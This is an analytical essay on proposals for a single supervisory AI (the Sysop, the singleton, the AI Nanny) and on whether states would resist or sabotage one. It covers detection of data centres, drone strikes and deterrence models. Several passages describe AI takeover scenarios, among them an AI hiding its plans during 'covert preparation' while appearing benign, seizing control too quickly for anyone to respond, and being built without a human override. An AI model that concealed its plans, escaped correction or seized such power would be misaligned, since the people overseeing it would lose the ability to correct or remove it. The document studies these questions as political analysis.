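# Resistance to a Central Supervisory AI: Why Governments and People Might Refuse It

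## The Sysop, the AI Nanny and the singleton

A supervisory AI is a single AI system with the authority and power to prevent certain acts by anyone in the world. Nobody has built one. The idea appears in a small body of writing, going back to about 2000, on how humanity might survive superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Advocates of a supervisory AI expect advanced technology to give more and more people the means of mass destruction, and they doubt that competing states can prevent this with treaties and police. They would instead have an AI stop wars, dangerous inventions and hostile AIs before they do damage.

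Even if someone could build a supervisory AI safely, whether people would accept it is a political question, because it would stand above every government, including those with nuclear weapons, and above billions of people who may never have agreed to it. The answer depends a good deal on which system they have in mind. Much of the vocabulary comes from three proposals: the Sysop of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the singleton of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI Nanny of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.

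### The Sysop Scenario

"Sysop" is computing slang for a system operator, the person who runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do. Yudkowsky was using the word by March 2000, in an online debate among transhumanists, people who hope to outgrow human limits through technology. His opponent, who signed as D. den Otter, wanted a group of people to upload their minds to computers at the same time and become superintelligent together. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) instead proposed a "Sysop Mind" that would give den Otter his upgrade and also stop him from harming anyone else. The Sysop Mind would have to stay more intelligent than den Otter. It would also have to either keep far stronger physical defences or let him act on the outside world only through a "Sysop API", a fixed menu of requests like the one an operating system offers to programs.

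A follow-up the next day, *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* (2000), explains why even selfish people should want this. Its example is a thousand evenly matched uploaded minds. If the laws of physics favour defence over attack, they can all live safely side by side, but Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely given the history of weapons. If attack has the advantage, they fight until one of them owns the Solar System. Each mind would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting everything, whereas a treaty would guarantee it a thousandth. They should prefer the treaty, because nobody gets a thousand times as much fun out of a thousand times as much mass. But they cannot verify one another's intentions, so they need a Sysop, an enforcer that is not one of them.

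A year later, Yudkowsky (2001) set out the full version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design document for the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He used "Friendly AI" for systems whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He expected that if a Friendly AI quickly reached superintelligence and invented nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules), it would probably become the one underlying operating system for the Solar System, and later for all of human space. His glossary defines the Sysop as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

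Daily life under the Sysop sounds permissive. Everyone alive can choose between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System (the world population was then about six billion), and staying on Earth. People may ask the Sysop for anything that does not break a few "citizenship rules", which forbid using it to kill someone, take more than one's share of resources, or upload and upgrade a person against that person's will. Communities can run their own virtual operating systems, which Yudkowsky named "Sysop skins", on top of the real one, though he doubted that the future would look so familiar. Someone who hates interference might never notice any unless he tried something forbidden, such as turning a piece of his own matter into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, in which case the command would fail.

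Yudkowsky still expected the Sysop to keep an unobtrusive presence even on an Earth full of people who had refused all of this, so that nobody could create an AI on a home computer in order to torment it. To prevent that, the Sysop would have to be able to detect what was happening inside every home computer.

### The deck of cards and the hell polis

Yudkowsky argued against giving each community its own system, as in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where most of humanity lives as software in independent "polises", each a few metres across and holding trillions of minds or more. Egan's polises are at peace because everyone in them is free, immortal and rich. Yudkowsky thought this overlooked the fact that a single aggressor can start a war. He did not know whether attack or defence would win at the limit of technology, and he saw problems either way.

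If attack is strong and every self-improving AI that reaches superhuman ability founds a polis with its own definition of friendliness, most will turn out well and a few will withdraw into themselves, but eventually one will be an aggressor. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. The aggressor would then swallow everyone not already defended by another superintelligence.

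He gave no numbers, but if each of n independent AIs has probability p of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 AIs and a 1% chance for each, the probability that all are harmless is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one aggressor is about 63%. That chance passes 50% at 69 AIs and reaches 95% at about 300. If the chance per AI is cut to 0.1%, the figure for 100 AIs falls to just under 10%, but it returns to 63% with 1,000 AIs.

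Multiplying the 0.99s together is valid only if the AIs are independent, meaning that one AI's turning out well tells us nothing about the next. Real AIs might share designs, training methods and the blind spots of the people who made them. If all 100 were copies of one design and always turned out good or bad together, the chance of at least one aggressor would fall back to 1%, the same as for a single AI, and the deck of cards would be no reason to prefer a Sysop. But in the bad case there would be 100 aggressors and nobody to resist them. The expected number of aggressors is one whether the AIs are independent or identical. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

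The argument also assumes that one aggressor is enough to cause disaster. If 99 good AIs can contain a bad one, then the 63% chance of at least one bad AI is the chance of a problem the others can handle, and a world of many AIs might be safer. The Sysop could also turn out bad. If each AI has a 1% chance of being bad, creating one looks much safer than creating a hundred. But for someone who puts that chance at 30%, a hundred AIs would almost certainly include aggressors and also about seventy AIs to oppose them, whereas a bad Sysop would have no opposition.

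If defence is strong, no outsider can break into any polis, even one whose rulers create and torture trillions of minds. Yudkowsky called such a place a "hell polis" and thought it a worse moral problem than war. Under a Sysop, no hell polis could arise, because the underlying system would step in as soon as anyone tried to build a virtual system that allowed such abuse.

This second argument rests only on the possibility of one such polis and the moral claim, which few people would dispute, that a community's independence does not entitle it to torture its members. It does not depend on any estimate of how often AIs turn out badly. But if walls are unbreakable, the Sysop cannot break them either, so it has to be underneath every community before any of them seals itself off. This makes consent difficult, because a country that wanted to wait a century behind its own defences and see how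 others fared would be putting itself beyond the Sysop's reach, which the Sysop exists to prevent.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, considered whether a worldwide network that pools human ideas and judgement could do the job of a supervisory AI. He granted that it could think of plans no individual could, but said it lacked a means of enforcement. A superintelligence could invent the necessary technology and use it under one set of motives, while a public, scattered network might come up with the same plan and fail to carry it out.

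### A prediction, later "junked"

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* leaves the decision about whether there should be a Sysop to the AI, not its programmers. Reasoning from its moral principles and the facts, the AI has to decide first whether it should acquire such power, and then whether a Sysop would do good. Yudkowsky thought it should acquire the power, because he believed that the tendency to abuse power is a product of human evolution and not a property of minds in general. He said openly that his conclusion depended on this claim. He would also have no reason to expect a Sysop if someone showed that the two problems were unreal or that a Sysop would not help.

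He also listed claims that, if true, would favour many independent civilisations. One was that no single entity can be trusted with power. Another was that the frustration of people who "just plain hate Sysops" would outweigh that of people in hell polises. The theory therefore included public resistance from the beginning, as a quantity for the AI to estimate, but did not give the public a vote.

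Yudkowsky took the same line in online exchanges both before and after *Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001. *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* (2001) describes a Sysop as a Friendly superintelligence that has decided on the role and would drop it if it stopped serving friendly ends. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing* (2001), he wrote that the scenario was a "prediction" and not a "decision". He used it to show that war between superhuman minds had at least one conceivable solution. His colleague Brian Atkins likewise wrote that the institute was "not about building a Sysop", and that an AI that stayed Friendly would not become something that wasn't worth the risks. Bone (2001), in *Re: Sysop yet again*, replied that this appeared tautological. He had a point, because people who fear an unaccountable ruler are unlikely to be reassured that its makers have left the decision to it.

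After a running quarrel over liberty that year, Yudkowsky told the critics on 6 December 2001 to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked", in another message in the *Politics of Dancing* thread. He had not changed his mind about the two arguments, but he said he could not explain the idea to "a substantial minority of human beings", because some part of the human brain made them see the Sysop as a tribal chief who grants favours and meddles. He thought it made sense to distrust powerful human minds, but that people were wrongly extending this distrust to minds of every kind. He conceded that people would more readily accept a colleague's variant, in which the controlling process is not conscious, though he found it less plausible.

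The episode is mixed evidence about whether people would accept a supervisory AI. Many of those who refused it were enthusiasts for advanced technology, who should have been among the most receptive. But they were a small, self-selected group, and Yudkowsky himself described their movement as full of anti-government rules of thumb. Den Otter had guessed in 2000 that the wider public would be no keener. He asked people to imagine a government that proposed implants to monitor and correct everyone's behaviour, and expected most to object. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be unacceptable from humans, given their record, but denied that the comparison applied to an AI.

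His next proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. He saw it as an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god", though he added that he would prefer such a god to extinction.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's term, the singleton, is more abstract than the other two. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

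A singleton can take many forms, good or bad. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could even be a moral code rather than an institution. Bostrom imagined a code that requires its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, the holdouts do better by joining, so the code may spread to everyone and steer the world as a government would. That kind of singleton forms through people going along with it, whereas a machine with overwhelming force could become one without their cooperation.

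A singleton does not have to be uniform or oppressive. It might contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, with its inhabitants deciding its goals. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so quietly that hardly anyone noticed it, as the Sysop would.

Bostrom argues for a singleton because some problems may be insoluble while the world has several independent leading powers. Arms races, for example, are expensive even when they do not end in war, and future weapons could make them fatal. A race to colonise space might use up resources that everyone would rather have kept. One state or group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it against the rest, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Bostrom also worries that evolutionary competition may favour ways of living that nobody would choose, and he argues that only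 an agency above all the competitors could change which ones it favours.

But he also noted the obvious danger. When a state goes bad today, others may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and better-run neighbours supply ideas and examples for reformers. All these remedies depend on other independent states, and under a singleton there would be none. With good enough surveillance and mind control, a bad singleton might last for ever. The supremacy that lets a singleton end arms races would also make its failures very hard to repair, so it is difficult to see how any design could remove this risk without losing some of that ability.

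He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that humanity will eventually form a singleton, partly because social organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to states to international bodies. The last step in that series is doubtful, since the United Nations has neither of the two powers in his definition. He suggested that support for a singleton could grow as coordination problems became more pressing, and that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. But if a singleton's disadvantages would outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" might lower the chance of one forming. He therefore saw resistance more favourably than Yudkowsky did, as something that might prevent a mistake.

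### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, started from a complaint about Yudkowsky's programme: nobody had any idea how to build a superintelligence that was sure to stay friendly. He proposed building something more modest first, to hold dangerous technology in check while people worked on the hard problem. The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, perhaps by the margin that separates humans from apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and physical, and would control a very large force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve an explicit set of goals. The programmers would give it:

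- strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence
- a mandate to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- a mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods such as food and housing
- a mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its other work
- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew beforehand
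- a mandate to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals.

The AI Nanny proposal rests on five premises: (1) it is not practical to halt the advance of technology; (2) as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and skill; (3) humans become less and less able to monitor events and intervene; (4) an AI Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence with a predictably good outcome; and (5) a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel called the first four empirical and likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgement.

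The fourth is the weakest. *Nanny AI*, a wiki article by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making such a system safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. An AI that has power over the whole planet and is strongly reluctant to change its goals needs to start with the right ones. Goertzel admitted that specifying them was "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He answered only "Oops" to the question of what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw shortly after launch.

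He acknowledged that people would not like the AI Nanny. He called it odious and said that much of his personality rebelled against it, but he defended it as he would defend government, as an offensive thing that human nature makes necessary. He also recognized that installing one would take something close to a world government. Either some party would set it up "without asking everybody else's permission", or the most powerful states would have to cooperate more closely than they do. He thought both were conceivable, and expected cooperation to come more easily once leaders understood the risks.

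### How the three differ

| | Sysop | AI Nanny | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Solar System, then all human space; blocks coercion and protects each person's share | The Earth; restrains dangerous technology and works against disease and scarcity | Whatever domain it rules; the definition sets no particular tasks |
| Duration | As long as the AI judges that the role does good | 200 years in the 2011 version | Open; possibly for ever |
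| Intelligence | Superintelligent | Somewhat above human | Any level; may not be an AI |
| Who controls it | The AI itself | The AI, within goals that humans wrote | Voters, a dictator, a machine, or nobody in particular |

The abstract of Goertzel's journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), allows for a version of the Nanny that would prevent superintelligence forever rather than only delay it.

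Resistance depends most on control, and both AI proposals leave humans little control once the system is running. In 2000, Yudkowsky decided against giving the programmers an override because he thought the anxiety it would cause everyone else outweighed the danger of not having one. Goertzel feared that others would capture and torture the developers if they suspected a secret password existed. Both men gave up a means of correcting the machine in order to reassure people who did not trust the builders.

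Acceptance of such a system is different from its legitimacy. Acceptance means that people or states go along with an authority for any reason, including fear, while legitimacy is the right to rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a widely held view that an authority can be effective, with enough people acquiescing in its claims, and still lack that right. A Sysop that nobody could disobey would have full compliance from its first day, but its right to rule would still be open to question.

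## The argument that opposition would stop a supervisory AI

One objection to a supervisory AI leaves aside whether it would have the right to rule and holds that it would never get the chance, because its opponents would stop it first. The argument has four premises:

1. Building and installing the system takes time, during which others can see it.
2. Enough states or people would rather not live under it.
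3. They have the means to stop or cripple it.
4. The builders cannot win them over or overpower them in time.

Therefore the project either fails or causes a conflict. The argument depends on all four premises. If the builders can work in secret, for instance, it makes no difference how many people would have objected.

### Whether others would see it

Training a powerful AI currently takes large buildings full of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could enforce international limits on AI. It concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That much power can run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre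 container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

A builder who deliberately hides a site has a better chance of avoiding detection. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. About a million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner, and some of these could be underground or underwater. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), satellites would probably detect an underwater site during construction, but a finished one would be much harder to find. The main obstacle to using an underwater site is that large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is far easier in a disused mine.

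Even when rivals can see a building, they may not know what it is for. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of a government that sees a rival stockpiling chips and concludes that the rival is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. A government can also underestimate a rival. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less hardware than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms.

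A project to build a supervisory AI would usually have to hide more than a data centre. Anyone installing the AI Nanny's surveillance systems and robots would very probably be noticed. But a Sysop that invented nanotechnology soon after reaching superintelligence might need no visible equipment until it was too late to object. So the visibility premise is strong for the AI Nanny but doubtful for the Sysop. It would be false if a small or disguised project could train the system and the system could then extend its control without anyone's help. Better algorithms make this more likely every year by reducing the computing power a given capability requires.

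### Whether enough of them would object

"Enough" does not mean a majority. One state that is able to wreck the project will do, however popular the project is elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. A supervisory AI would be a particularly clear case of such an advantage. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, point out that if the first such AI is American, its job includes stopping the Chinese one, which international law might treat as an act of war. They think other countries might respond to the prospect with a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Offering to share control may not overcome the opposition. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion guide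 to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American offer to put nuclear technology under an international agency. The Soviet Union refused, though it did not yet have a bomb of its own, because it expected the other members to outvote it.

This premise would be false if every state with the power to wreck the project preferred the supervisory AI to the alternative, or was helping to build it. Turchin and colleagues think most countries might give up their sovereignty for an AI Nanny after a disaster, such as an AI-based computer virus that devastated infrastructure around the world, but are unlikely to do so otherwise.

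### Whether they could stop it

Recent wars have made the physical part of this premise plausible. Between 8 and 18 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres. Three belonged to the internet company Yandex, which had practised for the loss of one of its six data centres and lost these three in four days. According to Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years, and a drone with a fairly light explosive load can do lasting damage. Connor Martin explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and that they are also hard to replace.

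But destroying a building does not necessarily destroy what was running in it. When Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, Amazon permanently lost access to the data at two of them, yet most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups. A supervisory AI could keep copies of itself in the same way. Its builders could also move underground or spread the training over many sites. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage requires security within a narrow range, tight enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other non-state groups but loose enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Builders who expect worldwide opposition have a strong reason to make it tighter. If they succeed, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), their rivals can only threaten missile strikes, which makes the situation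 dangerously unstable.

The four premises also leave out whether opponents would be willing to use their means. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists several reasons why China might not attack an American superintelligence project it feared. It might expect fierce retaliation. It might also never find the right moment, because the United States could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Ukraine attacked a nuclear-armed state, but it had already been fighting a full-scale war with it for more than four years. Its strikes are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but much weaker evidence that a country at peace would bomb one.

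Opponents could begin with milder measures than bombing, however. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, discusses an escalation ladder that starts with small, covert attacks. Starting small gives the builders a chance to back down and suits attackers who are unsure how much force they need.

### Whether the builders could win them over or overpower them

Turchin and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent AI might be good enough at finding agreements that benefit everyone to overcome resistance to global unification without a military takeover. It could offer this skill as a service that everyone would want to use. This is possible, but the AI cannot negotiate until it exists. In the years before then, human diplomats have to persuade rivals not to sabotage the project.

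Those diplomats would have trouble making a credible promise. Delaney notes that once a state has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals, the usual international pressures no longer make it keep its promises. He suggests that the United States might instead write into its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. A supervisory AI could have a similar rule, but other countries would need a way to check that the rule was there and that it worked.

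A supervisory AI might also be unable to overcome opposition by force. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of a major power's nuclear weapons before that power reacted, and he thinks dozens of warheads might survive. The premise that opposition would stop the AI would be false if the AI gained power too quickly for anyone to respond, or if its builders already included the strongest states. In the second case, Turchin and colleagues imagine most of the world joining peacefully and a coalition forcing the remaining "rogue states" to follow.

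Delaney's estimates give a rough idea of how much confidence such an argument deserves. He puts 70% on China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60% on China then delaying the American project by at least six months with attacks, and 60% on the United States backing down. The product is about 25%. The argument about a supervisory AI doesn't require the builders to back down, because its conclusion also holds if a conflict follows, so only the first two figures apply, and their product is 42%. The 70% might be higher for a project that openly aims to put an AI above every government, but even 100% would give only 60%. These are one researcher's guesses about one pair of countries, but they make it hard to treat the failure of a supervisory AI as certain.

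### Who can resist, and when

Before the system exists, people close to the project are best placed to stop it. The builders' own government can forbid the project, employees can leave, and suppliers can refuse to sell chips. Rival states can spy, sabotage the project, or launch a preventive attack because they expect to be weaker later. Turchin and colleagues warn that merely intending to build such an AI may attract the attention of foreign and domestic secret services. Most ordinary people have little influence at this stage, and many will not have heard of the project.

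Many more people can resist during installation. If the AI needs cameras, network access and machines in every country, any government could refuse to provide them, and the technicians and officials who would have to connect the AI could refuse to do so. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites a warning by Mark Walker that mass surveillance will meet widespread sabotage if it violates people's privacy excessively. An AI Nanny might face this resistance for years, but a superintelligence might avoid it by hiding what it was doing. *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's account of an AI takeover, which includes a stage of "covert preparation" in which the AI makes long-term plans while pretending to be nice. Bostrom had a hostile AI in mind, but a benevolent one that expected resistance would have the same reason to hide its plans.

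Once the AI rules, no outsider can resist it effectively, assuming it works as intended. Strikes and boycotts can work against human rulers because rulers need workers and soldiers, but an AI with its own robots may need neither. It might still give up power voluntarily, as Yudkowsky and Goertzel each allowed for. Otherwise, the only remaining threat to it comes from inside. Opponents can foresee this, so they have a reason to act early, when their information about the system is worst.

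### A model of exposure

Suppose opponents have a 20% chance per year of stopping a visible project. Nobody has measured this figure, and it is used here only to show how a project's duration affects its chance of survival. If the yearly chance stays constant, the probability that the project survives t years is 0.8ᵗ, which is 0.89 for six months and 0.33 for five years.

| Yearly chance of being stopped | Survives 6 months | Survives 2 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
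|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Acceptance lowers the yearly chance that the project is stopped. If the 20% comes from five equally dangerous states acting independently, each has a 4.4% chance per year of stopping it. Winning over four of them raises the project's chance of surviving five years from 0.33 to 0.80, the same as its chance of surviving one year against all five. In general, if a fraction f of the opponents remains, the probability of surviving t years is 0.8 raised to the power f × t. Halving the opposition therefore improves the odds of survival exactly as much as halving the time, so builders who doubt they can persuade anyone have a strong incentive to hurry.

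A fast takeoff, in which an AI goes from roughly human level to overwhelming power before others can respond, shortens only the last part of the period in which opponents could stop the project. The data centres may have been standing for years beforehand, and rivals who expect a fast takeoff know they must act before it starts. Suppose the chance of being stopped is only 5% a year for four and a half years, but rivals then panic, and the chance over the final six months is 50%. The project survives with probability 0.40, hardly better than in the original case.

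Uncertainty about the yearly chance of the project being stopped helps the builders. Suppose there are two equally likely cases: nobody seriously tries to stop the project, and the yearly chance is zero, or determined enemies do, and it is 40%. The average is still 20%, but the probability of surviving five years is now 0.54, because without serious opposition the project survives however long the work takes.

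The model also assumes that a stopped project never restarts. A strike may instead delay the builders by a year, after which they try again deeper underground.

### Too weak to supervise or too strong to accept

The builders could try to reduce opposition by making the system less powerful, but a supervisory AI weak enough for states to tolerate may be unable to supervise them. If it is strong enough to supervise them, states will fear it before it is built and will be unable to remove it afterwards.

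The dilemma is strict only if a supervisory AI needs more power to do its job than states will tolerate, and whether it does depends on the facts. Turchin and colleagues hope that for a system weaker than Goertzel's there may be a "Goldilocks' path" between its ability to control research and our ability to control it. Their most modest version is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI.

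Both limits can move. A frightening accident would raise the ceiling, since people tolerate more intrusion when the alternative looks worse. Technical progress raises the floor by letting dangerous AI run in smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, a number that human inspectors could plausibly cover. If dangerous AI could run at a hundredth of that size, the supervisor would have to watch 10,000 to 30,000 labelled data centres and pick out hidden ones from millions of ordinary commercial buildings with similar electricity use. That would be much more intrusive, so a Goldilocks path that exists today may close.

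An AI could also have the power to supervise without the power to resist removal. It might be able to find every illicit data centre on Earth and still be easy to bomb because it sits in a known building. But the vulnerability that protects the public from a bad supervisor also protects a cheating state from a good one. If any single nuclear power can destroy the AI, the AI can restrain that country only with the country's consent. If the whole world acting together cannot destroy it, people are right to fear that it will be permanent. In principle, a system could avoid both problems if a broad coalition could remove it but no single state could. There is little room for such a system when the holdout is a superpower, because an AI that can overrule the United States or China could probably defeat most coalitions as well. The Sysop proposal accepts an AI that the whole world could not remove.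 Several later proposals try to avoid the dilemma by dividing or limiting the AI's powers.

### Whether a ruling AI would stay united

A supervisory AI that nobody outside can remove might still break up from within. Palladium's magazine essay *God Hates Singletons* states this view most boldly: "Taking over the world is fatal." It argues that any large agent needs specialised parts, and that these develop interests of their own, as armies, intelligence agencies and big cities do within states. An external enemy can force the parts to cooperate, but a world ruler has none, so they begin to compete for power and sometimes go to war. The essay also argues that the ruler's values are unstable, because the concepts behind them stop fitting the world as the ruler changes it, much as the eighteenth-century idea of liberty has become harder to apply in modern America.

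If this argument is right, a supervisory AI cannot keep the peace for long or last forever. That would also undercut Bostrom's fear of a permanent bad singleton.

The evidence, however, comes almost entirely from human minds and institutions, and an AI may not share their divisions. A government department consists of people with their own careers and families, and it cannot copy its goals into a new recruit, whereas an AI can run many copies of one program with the same goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy think it plausible that AIs of similar design could coordinate better than humans, and that copies which share information perfectly might be better seen as parts of a whole than as individuals. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader suggests that a single AI might contain several "personalities" with different goals. Another replies that an AI able to rewrite itself could remove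 such conflicts.

Palladium answers that even parts that agree on ultimate values can have incompatible practical incentives, for example when two of them need the same resources to test rival plans. Copies that do different jobs for decades may also diverge. But the conflict is serious only if each part cares more about its own plan than about the shared goal. Humans tend to become attached to their own projects in this way. Whether the parts of an AI would do so depends on how its builders design and train it, and nobody has tested this at close to the scale of a world government.

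The mathematical results the essay cites, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, support its argument less than they appear to. The theorems limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself, which implies that an AI cannot have a complete proof of its own reliability. This does not mean that the AI will split into warring factions, any more than it means that two computers running the same software will turn against each other. Researchers' failure to design an AI with provably stable goals is a better reason to doubt an AI's stability, though an AI could be stable without anyone having proved it.

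The AI Nanny is meant to be temporary and to change slowly, so its values would be less prone to upheaval than those of the self-improving AI that Palladium describes. Even if it eventually fell apart, it could do its job first. A harmful supervisor could also do immense damage before it broke up, and the break-up might not return power to humans, because the warring parts might each keep some of its robots and weapons.

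## Why governments would resist

### What a state would lose

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. A supervisory AI would end that monopoly even if it left every court and police force in place, because it could overpower any army. A national government would then have roughly the status that a city council has today. It could run the schools and set taxes, as long as it did nothing the supervisor prohibited.

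Those prohibitions could extend far into ordinary policy, because the supervisor's decisions about which research is too dangerous would affect medicine, energy and industry as well as weapons. Governments that disagree with an international body today can usually go ahead at their own risk, but a supervisory AI would stop them.

A less obvious loss is the ability to bargain later. A government that accepts bad terms when it is weak can hope to renegotiate when it is stronger. China, for example, spent about a century getting rid of the treaties foreign powers had forced on it from 1842 onwards. It could do so because its rivals' strength was not permanent. A state under a supervisory AI might grow richer and more populous without ever gaining any means to threaten the AI or anything to withhold from it.

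Some states would lose more than others. A small country next to a hostile neighbour has little independence to give up, and a supervisor that stopped wars would protect it better than most alliances do. A dictator who rules by violence might lose all his power if the supervisor blocked coercion, as the Sysop would. The nuclear powers would lose a great deal because nobody can force them to surrender now. They are also the states best able to wreck the project.

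### Whether building it is an act of war

Turchin and colleagues warned that an AI built to stop other countries' AIs might provoke a nuclear strike. They compare it to the "Doomsday" bomb imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who thought that merely building a bomb able to kill all of humanity could be more provocative than a nuclear attack. The comparison is apt in one respect. In both cases, other countries have to react to what the machine will be able to do, because they may have no chance to respond once it acts.

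The law treats building the AI differently from using it. The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against another state but permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs. An American AI that physically destroyed a Chinese data centre would very probably violate the ban on force, but training such an AI on American soil is much harder to describe as an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They were answering Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Their argument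 is more convincing as a prediction of how frightened governments will justify themselves than as an interpretation of the law.

How much a supervisory AI would provoke other governments depends partly on its design. Turchin and colleagues cite AI researcher Daniel Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which attacks other AIs before they become dangerous, and a reactive one, which only limits the harm they can do. A reactive system would give other countries less reason to strike first. But a supervisory AI that has to stop a rival superintelligence may need to act before the rival does anything wrong, so its builders would be under pressure to make it proactive.

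An AI Nanny installed by agreement would need something close to a world government, as Goertzel acknowledged. Turchin and colleagues think such a government is unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions. Even a UN agency that only policed AI would need the authority to destroy laboratories, with cyber weapons and possibly nuclear ones. They regard such an agency as equivalent to a world government designed to contain AI, and they expect little or no support for it while the danger is only theoretical. Advocates therefore cannot offer an AI Nanny as a substitute for the political unity the world lacks, because installing it would require much of that unity.

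### Why promises may not be enough

Some governments might accept a supervisory AI in return for guarantees, such as a fixed share of its benefits and a promise to leave their domestic affairs alone. But the builder could break these guarantees most easily after the other governments had lost the means to enforce them, a difficulty political scientists call a commitment problem.

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some peaceful division that both would prefer. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why states may fight anyway, even when neither is mistaken about the other's strength. If power is about to shift quickly and by a large amount, the rising state can offer generous terms today, but it will want to revise them once it is strong. The declining state foresees this and attacks while it still can. James Fearon's earlier *Rationalist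 Explanations for War* (1995) makes a similar argument, stressing that the problem can arise even if states understand each other's motives perfectly and those motives never change, because no higher authority can enforce the bargain.

A supervisory AI could in principle be that enforcer, but only once it exists, and the danger of war is greatest while someone is building it.

Suppose that two states, a builder and a rival, each hold half of everything they value, which adds up to 1. If the rival goes to war now, it has a 50% chance of winning everything, and the war costs it 0.2 whoever wins. It therefore expects 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it lets the builder finish the supervisor, it will get 0.4 if the builder keeps its promises and 0.1 if the builder breaks them. Let q be the probability that the builder keeps them. Accepting the supervisor is then worth

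0.4q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.3q,

which is at least 0.3 only if q is at least two-thirds. A rival that gives the promises a 60% chance goes to war.

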